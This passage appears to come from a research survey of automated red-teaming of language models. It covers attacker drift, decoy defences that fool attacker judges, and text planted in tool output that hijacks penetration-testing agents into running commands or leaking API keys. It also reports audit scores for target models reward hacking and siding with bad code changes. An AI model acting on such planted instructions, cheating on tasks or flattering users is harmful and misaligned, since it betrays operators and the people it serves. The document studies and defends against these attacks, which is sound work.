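An attacker that poses as a user is in a similar position to the customer model, which echoed more often than the seller. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to training, since chat models mostly learn to serve customers and rarely to act as customers. An attacker built from an ordinary chat model has the same training. Its target is also polite, helpful and consistent, so the transcript fills with examples of the role the attacker is most likely to slip into.

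Other features of red-teaming may protect the attacker from drifting. A hotel and its customer can easily start cooperating because both want a booking, but an attacker and its target share no such aim. Many attackers, including GOAT, also receive their goal repeatedly. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attacker that is told at most turns that it is a red-teamer playing a part, and what it is trying to obtain. The Salesforce models received their instructions only once, at the start. PAIR's attacker is probably even less likely to drift, because it revises one prompt from outside the conversation and never has to keep up a character over many turns.

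The risk of drift also depends on the length of the conversation. GOAT's conversations end after five turns, before echoing usually began in the Salesforce study, but some automated audits allow 60 turns. The risk is probably greatest in long audits where the attacker plays a user and receives its goal only once.

All of this is inference, because neither *Echoing* nor *SPASM* tested an attacker with a harmful goal, and Anthropic's 13% covers one unusual kind of drift in models that are now old. Structured replies are also untested in red-teaming. They might weaken the attacks if a model that has to state "I am a red-teamer" in every reply refuses more often.

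### Context that the tester supplies

Text that accumulates during the run influences a drifting attacker. The tester's material can change the result just as much, and the two influences are easy to confuse.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied this with Petri, an auditing program in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools. They looked at three behaviors in coding tasks: following harmful instructions mixed in with harmless ones, cheating on impossible tasks (reward hacking), and supporting a bad code change under pressure (sycophancy). GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each behavior and auditor-target pair, the researchers compared an auditor with no extra material, one with a real codebase for inspiration, and one with transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark.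 They ran almost every combination 20 times, and three judge models scored the target from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

Only reward hacking changed consistently. The table gives the average scores.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
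| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The last row is alarming for anyone who relies on a single audit, because with the same auditor, Grok 4.5 looks almost free of reward hacking in one set-up and highly prone to it in another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were already near the bottom of the scale, so the codebase could lower them only slightly.

The transcripts probably did not raise the scores, because most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper. The abstract may have told the auditor more about what to look for. When the researchers described reward hacking differently, the increase disappeared, but real codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

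The researchers found no consistent effect of the codebase on sycophancy scores. It lowered the score in one pair (5.7 to 4.1) and raised it in another (3.4 to 5.0). They also found no consistent effect for harmful instructions, where refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol's requests left only two pairs to analyse.

None of this is steering, because the tester chose and supplied all the extra material, including the transcripts containing the target's own words. The attacker may also have stayed on its goal throughout. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor's choice of scenario, or that a realistic setting may have made the target less inclined to cheat. Under the second explanation, it was the target's behavior that changed.

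A tester who compares two runs to look for steering should therefore keep the supplied material the same in both. Otherwise, a changed paragraph in the attacker's instructions could easily cause the difference.

### An attack that turns into customer service

In this invented example, the target is an online shop's assistant, and the attacker's goal is to get another customer's home address. The target has no deceptive defence and only replies politely.

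| Turn | What the attacker does | What the target does | Does the attacker's message serve the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poses as a customer, gives someone else's order number and asks where the parcel went | Asks for the email address on the account | Yes |
| 2 | Claims to have lost access to that email and asks for the delivery address | Apologises, refuses and offers to trace the parcel | Yes |
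| 3 | Claims to be the account holder's sister and asks for the street name only | Refuses, explains the privacy rule and mentions a tracing form | Yes |
| 4 | Agrees that privacy matters and asks how the form works | Explains the form and adds that many customers find it confusing | Possibly, by building trust |
| 5 | Suggests clearer wording for the form | Thanks the attacker and asks for more ideas | No |
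| 6 | Drafts an apology to customers on the shop's behalf | Improves the draft | No |
| 7 | Adds a reminder that staff must never read out an address | Approves the reminder | No |
| 8 | Asks whether it can help with anything else | Says goodbye | No |

The attempt stops being valid at turn 5. Turn 4 could still be a tactic, since a real fraudster might chat about the form before asking again. At turn 5 the attacker is working on the shop's problem, and its message doesn't bring it closer to getting the address. Someone could defend that message too as a way to build trust, but the attacker never returns to the address. If it had asked at turn 7 for a sample form with a real customer's details filled in, turns 4 to 6 would have been part of the attack and the whole attempt would count as valid. A reviewer therefore has to read to the end before marking the turn where the attempt stops being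 valid.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal. This happens here at turn 5, when being friendly replaces getting the address as the attacker's goal. At turn 6 the attacker also takes on the target's role, a second kind of drift called echoing.

Replies 3 and 4 are the ones to replace with plain refusals in the substitution test, to see whether they steered the attacker.

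The final judge, however, checks only whether the target revealed an address. The target didn't, so the judge returns 0 and the report records "no failure found". That is true of the target's replies, but a reader will assume that the target withstood eight turns of pressure when it had only refused two requests. If 20 of 50 attempts drift in this way, the report still shows 0 successes out of 50, although the attacker kept up the attack to the end in only 30 of them. Any weakness that appears only after long pressure has had far less testing than the report implies.

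Real scoring rules have this gap. In the Petri audits from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the judge scores the target's worst behavior anywhere in the conversation. This works well if the attacker succeeds and then drifts, because the success still counts. But if the attacker drifts before succeeding, a target that clearly refused once at turn 3 gets the same score as one that resisted for eight turns, and nobody will notice the difference unless the attacker is scored too.

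### Signs of drift and ways to limit it

The Salesforce judge's list of signs can be adapted for attack transcripts. Drift is likely when the attacker:

- speaks for the target's side, for example by writing "we" for the company under test;
- offers the target help, or asks whether there is anything else it can do;
- repeats the target's reasons for refusing as its own opinion;
- goes several turns without a request that could bring the goal closer;
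- stops mentioning the goal in its private notes.

None of these is proof, because attackers often play a part on purpose. An attacker posing as the shop's manager will write "we", for example. If its private notes include a reason for the pose, that usually shows the pose was deliberate, so the tester should save the notes along with the messages. A judge model can pick out suspicious transcripts, but the disagreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is a good reason to have a person read them.

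Luo and Laban also measured drift with questions. They asked each client model about its values, worries and motives before the conversation, then put the same questions again during it, in separate calls that never entered the transcript. A second model turned the answers into vectors, and the drift at turn t was

Driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the later one and E converts text into a vector. A value of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. A tester could ask an attacker to state its goal in the same way. The danger is that the attacker recites the goal correctly from its instructions while its messages ignore it, so a good answer is weaker evidence than a bad one.

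Reminding a model of its role helps only if the reminder is in the right place. Shekkizhar and colleagues added the model's identity to its own earlier messages every few turns. The models began to copy the reminder into their messages to their partner, and the role confusion often got worse. In a red-teaming run, this could reveal to the target that it is under attack. The reminder belongs in the attacker's instructions or in a private field that the program removes before sending each message.

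Many attack programs, including PAIR and GOAT, have a private place for the attacker's notes. A line stating the goal and how the next message serves it would be easy to add there. Given the Salesforce result, this is the remedy to try first, with a short trial to check that the attacker still breaks a target known to be weak.

The program can also remove a drifting conversation before it uses up the budget. The attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) explores several versions of a conversation at once, and its program drops malformed or off-topic branches at every turn. This filter would catch an attacker that had started writing verse, but it could well miss the customer-service example, where parcels and privacy are on topic throughout. To catch that kind of drift, the filter has to check at each turn whether the attacker is still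 trying to get the address, while allowing it to work towards the request slowly.

Shorter conversations give drift less time to develop. When Anthropic gave its two copies of Claude the option to end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual phrases appeared. Limiting conversation length is a poor general solution for an attacker, because some attacks need many turns to work, and a five-turn limit would leave them untested.

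## When a false answer convinces the attacker that it has succeeded

Drift is accidental, but a target's operator can also mislead an attacker on purpose. The most direct way is to send a decoy answer, a harmless reply written to look as if the attack succeeded. A single convincing decoy can end a PAIR or X-Teaming run with most of its budget unused. ProAct, a defence that Zhao and colleagues released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, uses such decoys.

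### How ProAct makes a decoy

ProAct sits between the target and its users. It has three components, each a language model with its own prompt.

1. A detector decides whether to send a decoy. In the main description, it reads the whole conversation and votes several times on whether the user means harm. If neither side wins by at least two votes, it considers the request again. A prompt in the appendix has the detector check instead whether the target refused. The detector also sums up the topic in a few words.
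2. A writer composes the decoy from that topic. It does not work directly from the user's request, which makes it less likely to produce something harmful by accident. The sample decoy in its prompt agrees to help, prints a string of emoji codes and gives a web address for decoding the "instructions" inside. The prompt also bans phrases such as "educational purpose" that might give the decoy away.
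3. An evaluator stands in for the attacker's judge. If it finds the decoy harmless, its reasons go back to the writer, which tries again. The loop ends when the evaluator calls the decoy harmful or the attempts run out, and ProAct then sends the latest version.

The effect on a test depends on which of the two descriptions of the detector is correct. If ProAct replaces only refusals, a request that the target answers still produces a real jailbreak, and the decoys help only by stopping the attacker before it finds such a request. If ProAct replaces the reply to every request that looks malicious, it also blocks harmful answers that the target would have given.

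### How often decoys pass as real

Zhao and colleagues measured how often the writer's decoys fooled each of three evaluator models. They limited the writer to one kind of encoding in some runs and allowed any trick in others.

| What the writer could use | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 only (each letter moved 13 places in the alphabet) | 84% | 77% | 59% |
| Hexadecimal code only | 92% | 85% | 77% |
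| Any trick | 99% | 86% | 89% |

GPT-5 was the hardest to fool with a fixed encoding, but it lost that advantage when the writer was free to choose. The evaluator is instructed to look for specific harmful details and not to accept an opening "Sure" as enough. Meaningless text that looked encoded still often passed, presumably because a model can't easily tell an encoded recipe from noise.

These rates probably overstate how well decoys would work on an unfamiliar judge, because the writer could revise each decoy using feedback from the evaluator it had to fool. In a separate check that partly avoids this problem, a judge from earlier work on persuasion attacks scored 100 decoys that ProAct had sent to PAIR, on a scale from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full, detailed compliance). The decoys averaged 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge model and 4.52 with GPT-5. ProAct's own evaluator was GPT-4.1-mini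 by default, so the GPT-5 score is more informative. It suggests that a tester cannot count on a stronger judge model to recognise a decoy.

### What happened to the attack success rate

The main experiment covered six targets: Vicuna-13B, Llama-3-8B, two Qwen2.5 models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4.1-mini. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, X-Teaming and DAGR, an earlier single-prompt method developed by some of the same researchers. The goals came from four datasets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1-mini also served as the attacker, the attacker's evaluator and, by default, all three ProAct components. The table gives the ASR for one target, GPT-4.1-mini, before and after the researchers added ProAct.

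| Attack | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 6% → 2% | 82% → 4% | 68% → 6% | 83% → 0% |
| DAGR | 86% → 42% | 90% → 30% | 88% → 36% | 85% → 37% |
| X-Teaming | 77% → 18% | 98% → 70% | 94% → 67% | 96% → 71% |

The HarmBench column alone is misleading about X-Teaming, which kept most of its success on the other three datasets. The column's results for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS may also have been swapped, since TAP broke GPT-4.1-mini on only 6% of HarmBench goals but 68% to 83% elsewhere, and GPT-OSS on 78% of HarmBench goals but only 6% to 13% elsewhere. A second table in the paper also gives DAGR's HarmBench score under ProAct as 46%, so small differences between these figures mean little.

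Across all the attacks and datasets, ProAct lowered the average ASR by 28 to 59 percentage points, depending on the target. ProAct's evaluator was the same model as the attacker's, but its success did not depend on this, since the ASR was still between 17% and 20% when GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-5 replaced ProAct's evaluator. The quality of the writer mattered more, with the ASR falling from 35% with GPT-4.1-nano to 19% with GPT-5.

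To credit the decoys with this protection, we need to compare them with plain refusals. On 3,817 AIR-Bench goals, X-Teaming succeeded against an undefended GPT-OSS 88.7% of the time. Detection alone left the rate at 86.6%, and the full system lowered it to 29.7%. This is good evidence that the decoys caused most of the reduction in that setting.

The results for GPT-4.1-mini are less clear. A filter that used ProAct's detector but answered with a refusal held X-Teaming's success rate to 60%, 66% and 78% on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench. ProAct alone did about as well, with 70%, 67% and 71%. The two together held it to 14%, 20% and 28%. Since both use the same detector, it is unclear why combining them would help so much, unless the refusals gave ProAct more chances to send a decoy.

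### Which judge produced the final score

Zhao and colleagues write that they took the ASR from the attack frameworks' own reports of jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with their results. If those reports used the in-loop verdicts, a good decoy defence should have raised the ASR, but it fell.

In the appendix, the researchers counted how many successful defences on AIR-Bench happened because the attacker's evaluator wrongly classified a decoy as a jailbreak, which ended the attack. The share was 73% to 81% for PAIR, 84% to 88% for TAP and 79% to 95% for X-Teaming, but only 29% to 56% for DAGR. (The text gives the overall average as 69%, but the table entries average about 74%.) These runs ended with an in-loop verdict of success, yet the researchers counted them as defences, so something must have overruled that verdict.

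The paper does not specify how the replies were judged. The researchers may have used a separate classifier, or they may have marked every reply they knew to be a decoy as a failure, which the defence's operator can do but an outside tester cannot. If a separate model judged the replies, it probably counted some decoys as successes too. Part of the 67% to 71% that X-Teaming kept on three datasets could then be harmless replies.

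### The same decoys can push the score either way

A hypothetical test shows both effects. Suppose an attacker tries 100 goals against an undefended target and achieves 60 of them. The operator then adds decoys, and in 50 of the 100 runs the in-loop judge accepts a decoy before anything harmful appears, which ends the run. Without the decoys, 30 of those runs would have really succeeded and 20 would have failed. The decoys don't affect the other 50 runs, which produce 30 real successes and 20 failures.

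| Set-up | Real successes counted | Decoys counted | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Decoys, and the in-loop judge also gives the final verdict | 30 | 50 | 80% |
| Decoys, and an independent final judge rejects all of them | 30 | 0 | 30% |

Nothing differs between the last two rows except the judge that reads the transcripts. The errors come from different goals, which is easier to see in symbols. Let B be the number of goals the attacker would break without decoys (60), L the number of those lost to early stopping (30), and X the number it would have failed anyway but on which it accepts a decoy (20). Then, out of 100 goals,

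ASR with the in-loop judge = B + X = 80%

ASR with an independent judge = B − L = 30%

Decoys raise the in-loop score on goals where the target would have resisted the attack anyway, and they lower the independent score on goals where the attack would otherwise have succeeded.

An independent judge that accepts some of the decoys gives a score in between. If it accepts a share f of them, the score is B − L + f(L + X). With f = 0.6, the score is 60%, the same as for the undefended target, although half of the 60 counted successes are harmless text. A plausible score is therefore not evidence that decoys had no effect on the test. To find out, the tester has to read the replies that ended the runs.

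### Keeping the attacker busy

Whereas ProAct tries to end an attack early, *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to prolong it to waste the attacker's time and money. One of its four components delays replies and keeps them vague. Another writes long, technical-sounding answers meant to persuade the attacker that it is close to a jailbreak. The other two record the attack and adjust the defence as the conversation goes on.

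This kind of deception can lower an ASR even without a false success. An attacker limited to ten turns may use all ten to follow up promising replies that lead nowhere, when a plain refusal at turn two would have made it change its approach.

Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 prepared attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns, with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-8B as targets, all now old models. A judge scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). The researchers used three measures:

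- ASR is the share of conversations with at least one reply scored 4 or higher.
- The mislead success rate is the share with at least one reply scored exactly 2.
- Attack resource consumption is the average number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, used per conversation.

HoneyTrap's average ASR was 6% to 14% depending on the target, compared with 11% to 26% for the best of four other defences on each target. Its mislead success rate was 53% to 67%, but this isn't the share of attackers it fooled, because the measure uses only the target's replies. Self-Reminder, one of the defences used for comparison, reminds the target to behave responsibly and involves no deception, yet it was scored as misleading the attacker in 21% to 32% of conversations. The measure evidently counts vague or half-helpful replies, whether or not the attacker believes them.

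The resource measure has a similar weakness. HoneyTrap's instructions ask for "excessively detailed" answers, and longer answers use more tokens even if the attacker sees through them. The size of the effect is also unclear. Li and colleagues report an overall increase of 149%, an advantage of 39% to 62% over the other defences on GPT-3.5-turbo and, elsewhere in the paper, resource use by attackers that is 19.8 times higher.

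They had a second judge model and human readers check a sample of 100 conversations, and state that HoneyTrap had the lowest ASR with every judge. But their table shows a slightly lower ASR for Self-Reminder, at 2% against HoneyTrap's 7% with the judge model and 5% against 6% with the human readers. These gaps could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. HoneyTrap had the highest mislead success rate in both checks, but the rate differed a good deal between them, at 42% and 54%.

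Li and colleagues also report that HoneyTrap held up against an adaptive attacker. In security research, this usually means an attacker that knows about the defence and changes its methods to get round it. Here the researchers rewrote the original harmful requests as single, engineered prompts, some of which asked the target for an "aligned" and an "unaligned" answer side by side. ASR ranged from 2% to 17%, and the mislead success rate from 13% to 74%. The prompts are a reasonable test of whether HoneyTrap works outside long conversations, but an attacker that sends one prepared prompt cannot respond to deception. The paper describes no live attacker model in the longer conversations either, so the experiments do not show how often HoneyTrap would steer an automated attacker.

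*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, October 2025) uses a fine-tuned Llama-3 model to add a follow-up question to the target's safe answer, as bait to get a malicious user to reveal more of their plan. Against ActorAttack, a multi-turn method, GPT-4o alone stopped 20% of attacks and the full system stopped 98%. The test set contained no harmless requests, so a system that blocked every message would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues call the manuscript a very simple preprint without large-scale measurements. The idea still matters for automated red-teaming, because an attacker model that answers such questions openly could give away its goal.

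### Real protection or a gullible attacker

In the invented test, 30% correctly measures how often this attacker would get harmful material out of the defended target. A criminal who downloads PAIR, runs it unchanged and collects whatever it returns will mostly collect decoys. Decoys are especially likely to fool people who attack on a large scale, since they can't read every result. Zhao and colleagues can therefore fairly claim that their defense offers real protection, at least against the tools they tested.

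A developer usually wants to know what a determined person could get the target to do, and for that 60% is closer to the truth. Someone who wants a phishing email will notice that the reply doesn't contain one and ask again, and it takes very little work to make an attack program continue after an apparent success. The 30% therefore mostly measures how easily the attacker's in-loop judge can be fooled. A better judge would raise the score even if the target stayed the same.

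The more reasonable reading depends partly on how hard the answer is to check. Anyone who tries to decode a meaningless string will quickly find out that it is meaningless. A false recipe in fluent technical language could mislead a novice for much longer, and may cause the novice to give up. Deception probably offers more protection in the recipe case, but neither ProAct's nor HoneyTrap's experiments included people trying to use the answers. The protection may also weaken as decoys become better known and attackers learn to look for them.

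### An attacker that checks its answers

A tester can separate the two readings with an attacker that verifies each apparent success and keeps going until its budget runs out. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested one. The comparison needs three runs with the same goals and budget, all scored by the same independent judge:

1. The ordinary attacker against the target without the decoy defence.
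2. The ordinary attacker against the defended target.
3. The checking attacker against the defended target.

In the invented test, the first two runs give 60% and 30%. If the third also gives 60%, the decoys stopped only attackers that believed them, and a more careful attacker can still exploit the target's weaknesses. If it gives 35%, the defence does more than make attackers stop early. The detector may be blocking harmful answers, or the decoys may be replacing refusals that the attacker would otherwise learn from. Running the checking attacker against the undefended target too would show whether the checks themselves make it better or worse.

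Letting the attacker continue after a success, as Panfilov and colleagues did in their PAIR runs, is not enough on its own to stop a decoy from misleading it. If a decoy gets the top score, the attacker will probably keep refining the prompt that produced it, and may use its remaining attempts to collect more decoys.

Base64, hexadecimal, binary, ROT13 and Morse code all follow fixed rules, so a simple first check can be to decode the reply with ordinary software and see whether it contains readable text. The attacker can also ask the target to repeat the answer in plain language. Catching a decoy that decodes into harmless prose, or that was never encoded, requires a list of what a real answer must contain. For the phishing email, the list would be a readable message, a believable pretext and a request for login details.

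Such a list works less well for instructions that a tester can't safely try out, because a confident false answer may contain all the right elements. Some goals avoid this problem. For example, if the tester hides a made-up password in the target's instructions, the tester can simply search each reply for it. If checks are so strict that the attacker rejects real but incomplete answers, it will report too few successes.

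A tester with no budget for another test can still use the transcripts of an ordinary one to count the runs that stopped on a reply the final judge later rejected. The invented test has 50 such runs. The attacker never finished those goals, so without the early stops its ASR could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%. Excluding those runs leaves 30 successes in 50, or 60%. This matches the ASR against the undefended target only because the decoys stopped the same proportion of breakable and unbreakable goals. A defence that sends a decoy whenever the target refuses will probably stop more runs on the goals where the target is strongest, and excluding those runs would make the target look weaker than it is.

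## When planted text misleads an attacker that uses tools

The decoys in ProAct and HoneyTrap reach the attacker only through the target's chat replies, but an attacker that uses tools also reads many other things. A penetration-testing agent, for example, is a language model that tries to break into a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It uses ordinary hacking tools to scan networks, open web pages and read files, and chooses its next command based on the results. The tested side controls almost everything the agent reads and may have planted some of it. Many companies keep honeypots, which are fake systems built only to attract intruders, and honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys that expose anyone who uses them.

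Attackers that use tools provide the most direct evidence that an attacker can be steered during a run. They have to read the target's output to do their job, and researchers can check the results without a judge model. For example, they can check whether the agent retrieved a secret file from the real target, or whether the honeypot's log contains the agent's own password.

### Orders hidden in the target's output

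Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, were among the first to use prompt injection as a defence against attacker models. They describe an agent's run as a chain of steps. At step t, the agent A has a goal and reads the state of its environment, envₜ. It then chooses an action aₜ, which changes the environment:

A(goal, envₜ, t) → aₜ → envₜ₊₁

The Mantis defence replaces envₜ with Mantis(envₜ), a version that contains text the defender chose. This lets the defender influence what the agent does next without access to the agent's instructions or machine.

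Mantis runs fake services alongside the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious flaw. It plants its text only after an agent has broken into one of them. By then the agent has shown hostile intent, and Pasquini and colleagues found that agents were easier to manipulate once they had made some progress. The planted instructions either keep the agent busy with pointless actions or get it to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

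Mantis was more than 95% effective in simulated attacks using the older models GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5. A defence counted as successful only if the agent failed to break in and the sabotage worked. Mantis also hides its text from human readers with HTML comments and terminal control codes, so an operator watching the agent's screen might see nothing unusual. Testers therefore need to save the raw output that the model received.

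Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, hijacked agents built with CAI, an open-source framework from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. They had an agent examine a web server they controlled. One page contained an encoded command and a note presenting it as evidence of a vulnerability. The agent reported finding a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. Running it would have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer, but the researchers stopped the agent less than 20 seconds after it first contacted the server. In another variant, the agent sent the server its own settings, including an API key (a password for an online service).

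All 14 variants worked against unprotected agents. CAI already put markers around the server's output telling the model to treat it as data, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the markers made the planted text seem more trustworthy. They then added four layers of defence, after which none of the attacks worked. They report that the defence adds a delay of under 12 milliseconds and has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. These are the researchers' own figures for attacks they had designed, so they are weak evidence of how the defence would handle a new attack.

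Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point to flaws in coding assistants, including Amazon Q Developer, Google Jules and GitHub Copilot, that are similar to those in hacking tools. An agent that reviews a stranger's code also reads the stranger's comments, documentation and configuration files, any of which could contain text written to influence the review.

### Misleading an agent without giving it orders

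Planted text can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. The agent still pursues its own goal, but acts on false evidence. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) developed 15 techniques for defending a network against attacker models. Most of these techniques need no prompt injection. For example, a false log entry might persuade the agent that a machine is not worth attacking, or a fake password might lead it to a decoy.

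The techniques exploit several traits of these agents. Agents tend to favour flaws that look like textbook examples, so an obvious fake can draw them away from a real one. They often follow one lead until they exhaust it. Some also have short memories. For example, PentestGPT, an early agent, kept only the last five commands in its chat history. A defender can also plant text that triggers the model's safety training and makes the agent refuse to continue.

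Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had a 100% success rate in protecting 11 practice machines, each built with weaknesses for hackers to find. They assumed that nobody would help an agent that got stuck in a loop. This is reasonable for a criminal running hundreds of cheap attacks at once, but a professional tester might notice the loop and restart the agent.

The two mechanisms call for different checks.

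| | Injected instruction | False evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | An order, such as to run a command | A claim about the system, such as a fake password or log entry |
| Why it works | The model obeys text that it should treat as data | The model believes text that it has to read to do its job |
| Effect on the agent's goal | The agent may abandon it | The agent keeps it but looks in the wrong place or accepts a false result |
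| Possible check | Look for text that gives the model orders | Test the claim, for example by trying to log in with the password |

False evidence is probably harder to defend against than planted orders. An agent can ignore every order in the target's output without losing anything it needs, but it can't ignore every claim, because it has little other information about the target. A defender can also combine the two. The page that hijacked CAI contained an order, and the agent followed it partly because the page presented the order as evidence of a vulnerability.

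### False feedback that builds on earlier replies

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a honeypot for penetration-testing agents that also combines a false claim with a request. The honeypot sits at web addresses that ordinary visitors have no reason to open. A language model writes its replies, using the agent's earlier requests and the real application's behavior to keep the deception consistent. At first, the replies only hint at a weakness. If the agent keeps probing, the hints become stronger, and eventually they include the false claim that privileged access requires an API key. An agent that believes this may look up its own key and send it.

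Wang and colleagues paired eight agents with two models each and ran every pair three times per condition. The application contained a real SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor slip database commands into an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the agent used this flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. Adding up the results for the individual agents gives these totals:

| Defence | Agent exploited the real flaw | Defender captured the agent's API key |
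|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 runs | Not applicable |
| One fixed fake reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Changing replies, with the trap after three interactions | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.8% without a defence to 79.2% with AgentTrap, but the effect varied widely between agents. Eleven of the 16 agent-model pairs did as well against AgentTrap as against no defence. Two pairs, CAI and PentestAgent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounted for five of the eight lost successes. These two agents also gave up all nine keys, six on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

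## Checking the judge that turns transcripts into a score

The AgentTrap researchers could simply count retrieved flags, but most jailbreak tests end in a piece of text, and a judge has to decide whether that text is harmful. Three different faults can make the resulting score wrong:

- The judge errs at random. It misreads some replies in either direction, and may give a different verdict on the same reply if asked again.
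- Text in the reply misleads the judge. An apology at the start may hide the harmful content after it, or a decoy may pass as a real answer.
- The attacker searches until the judge errs. Each verdict may be fairly reliable, but an attacker that tries many times and stops at the first acceptance will tend to find the mistakes.

Having the judge score the same transcript again exposes random error but does little about misleading text, which will usually mislead the judge the second time too. How much searching for high scores distorts the result depends on the number of attempts as much as on the judge.

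### Same replies, different judges

One simple way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with a second judge's on the same replies. Erez and colleagues did this with Garak, a widely used open-source scanner that sends attack prompts to a model and scores the replies. They ran 25 of its attack categories three times against each of three targets (Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), which produced about 23,000 prompt–response pairs. Most of Garak's own judges are fixed rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. The researchers compared Garak's verdicts with those of Grok 4.1, which was given a general description of what counts as a successful attack.

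Their measure is the disagreement rate, the share of replies on which two judges E₁ and E₂ give different verdicts:

D = (1/N) · Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

Here yᵢ is the target's reply to prompt xᵢ, and each term is 1 if the judges disagree and 0 if they agree. D was above 5%, the researchers' threshold for a closer look, in 22 of the 25 categories, and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

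The ASRs from two judges can differ by at most D, and they often differ by less because opposite disagreements cancel out. If one judge accepts ten replies that the other rejects, and rejects ten that the other accepts, their ASRs are the same. Similar ASRs are therefore weak evidence that two judges agree, so a tester has to compare the verdicts one by one.

Erez and colleagues estimated which judge was right by having GPT-5.2 check each reply in several steps, without showing it the other verdicts. Across the 22 categories with high disagreement, Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies, and Grok 4.1 agreed with it on 89%. In the Misleading category, Garak's judge agreed with it on only 2%. The fixed rules were still better in four categories, so the most expensive judge isn't always the best choice. Accuracy rose to 88.6%, for an extra $1.66 per scan, when Grok 4.1 replaced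 Garak's judges only where it helped most. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 and gave 89.3%.

These accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with another language model. The first author did the only human check, labelling 200 replies and agreeing with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes. The 93% is reassuring about average accuracy, but the sample had only about eight replies per category, and the labeller had helped design the study. If Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 share some mistakes, the 89% is too high.

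Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. They calculate this range by taking the share of replies in a category on which Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree, and adding it to and subtracting it from the ASR. This is a worst case, which assumes that every disagreement goes in the same direction. However, their table lists 59.5% agreement for one category, which would widen the range to about 40 points either way.

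Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, because they may define success differently. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) attacked six models and scored the same conversations in two ways. The ASR was 97.6% to 100% when a reply needed only one critical item from a checklist of usable harmful detail to count as a success, and 66.7% to 78.6% when it needed every critical item. A tester has to choose a definition before measuring a judge's errors, since the same verdict can be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

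### Judges compared with human readers

Developers usually validate a judge on fairly ordinary replies, but red-teaming produces strange ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges under three changes common in red-teaming: attacks can distort the target's output, each target has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

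The researchers collected replies from four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and five attacks, including PAIR. Human readers scored 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled about a third of the replies themselves and hired annotators for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

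They then tested four judge models on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. When the attacker sent the harmful request unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

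A different cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. The researchers measured how often another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply above a harmless one, which does not depend on the cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 64% for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and 48% for a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to improve the string.

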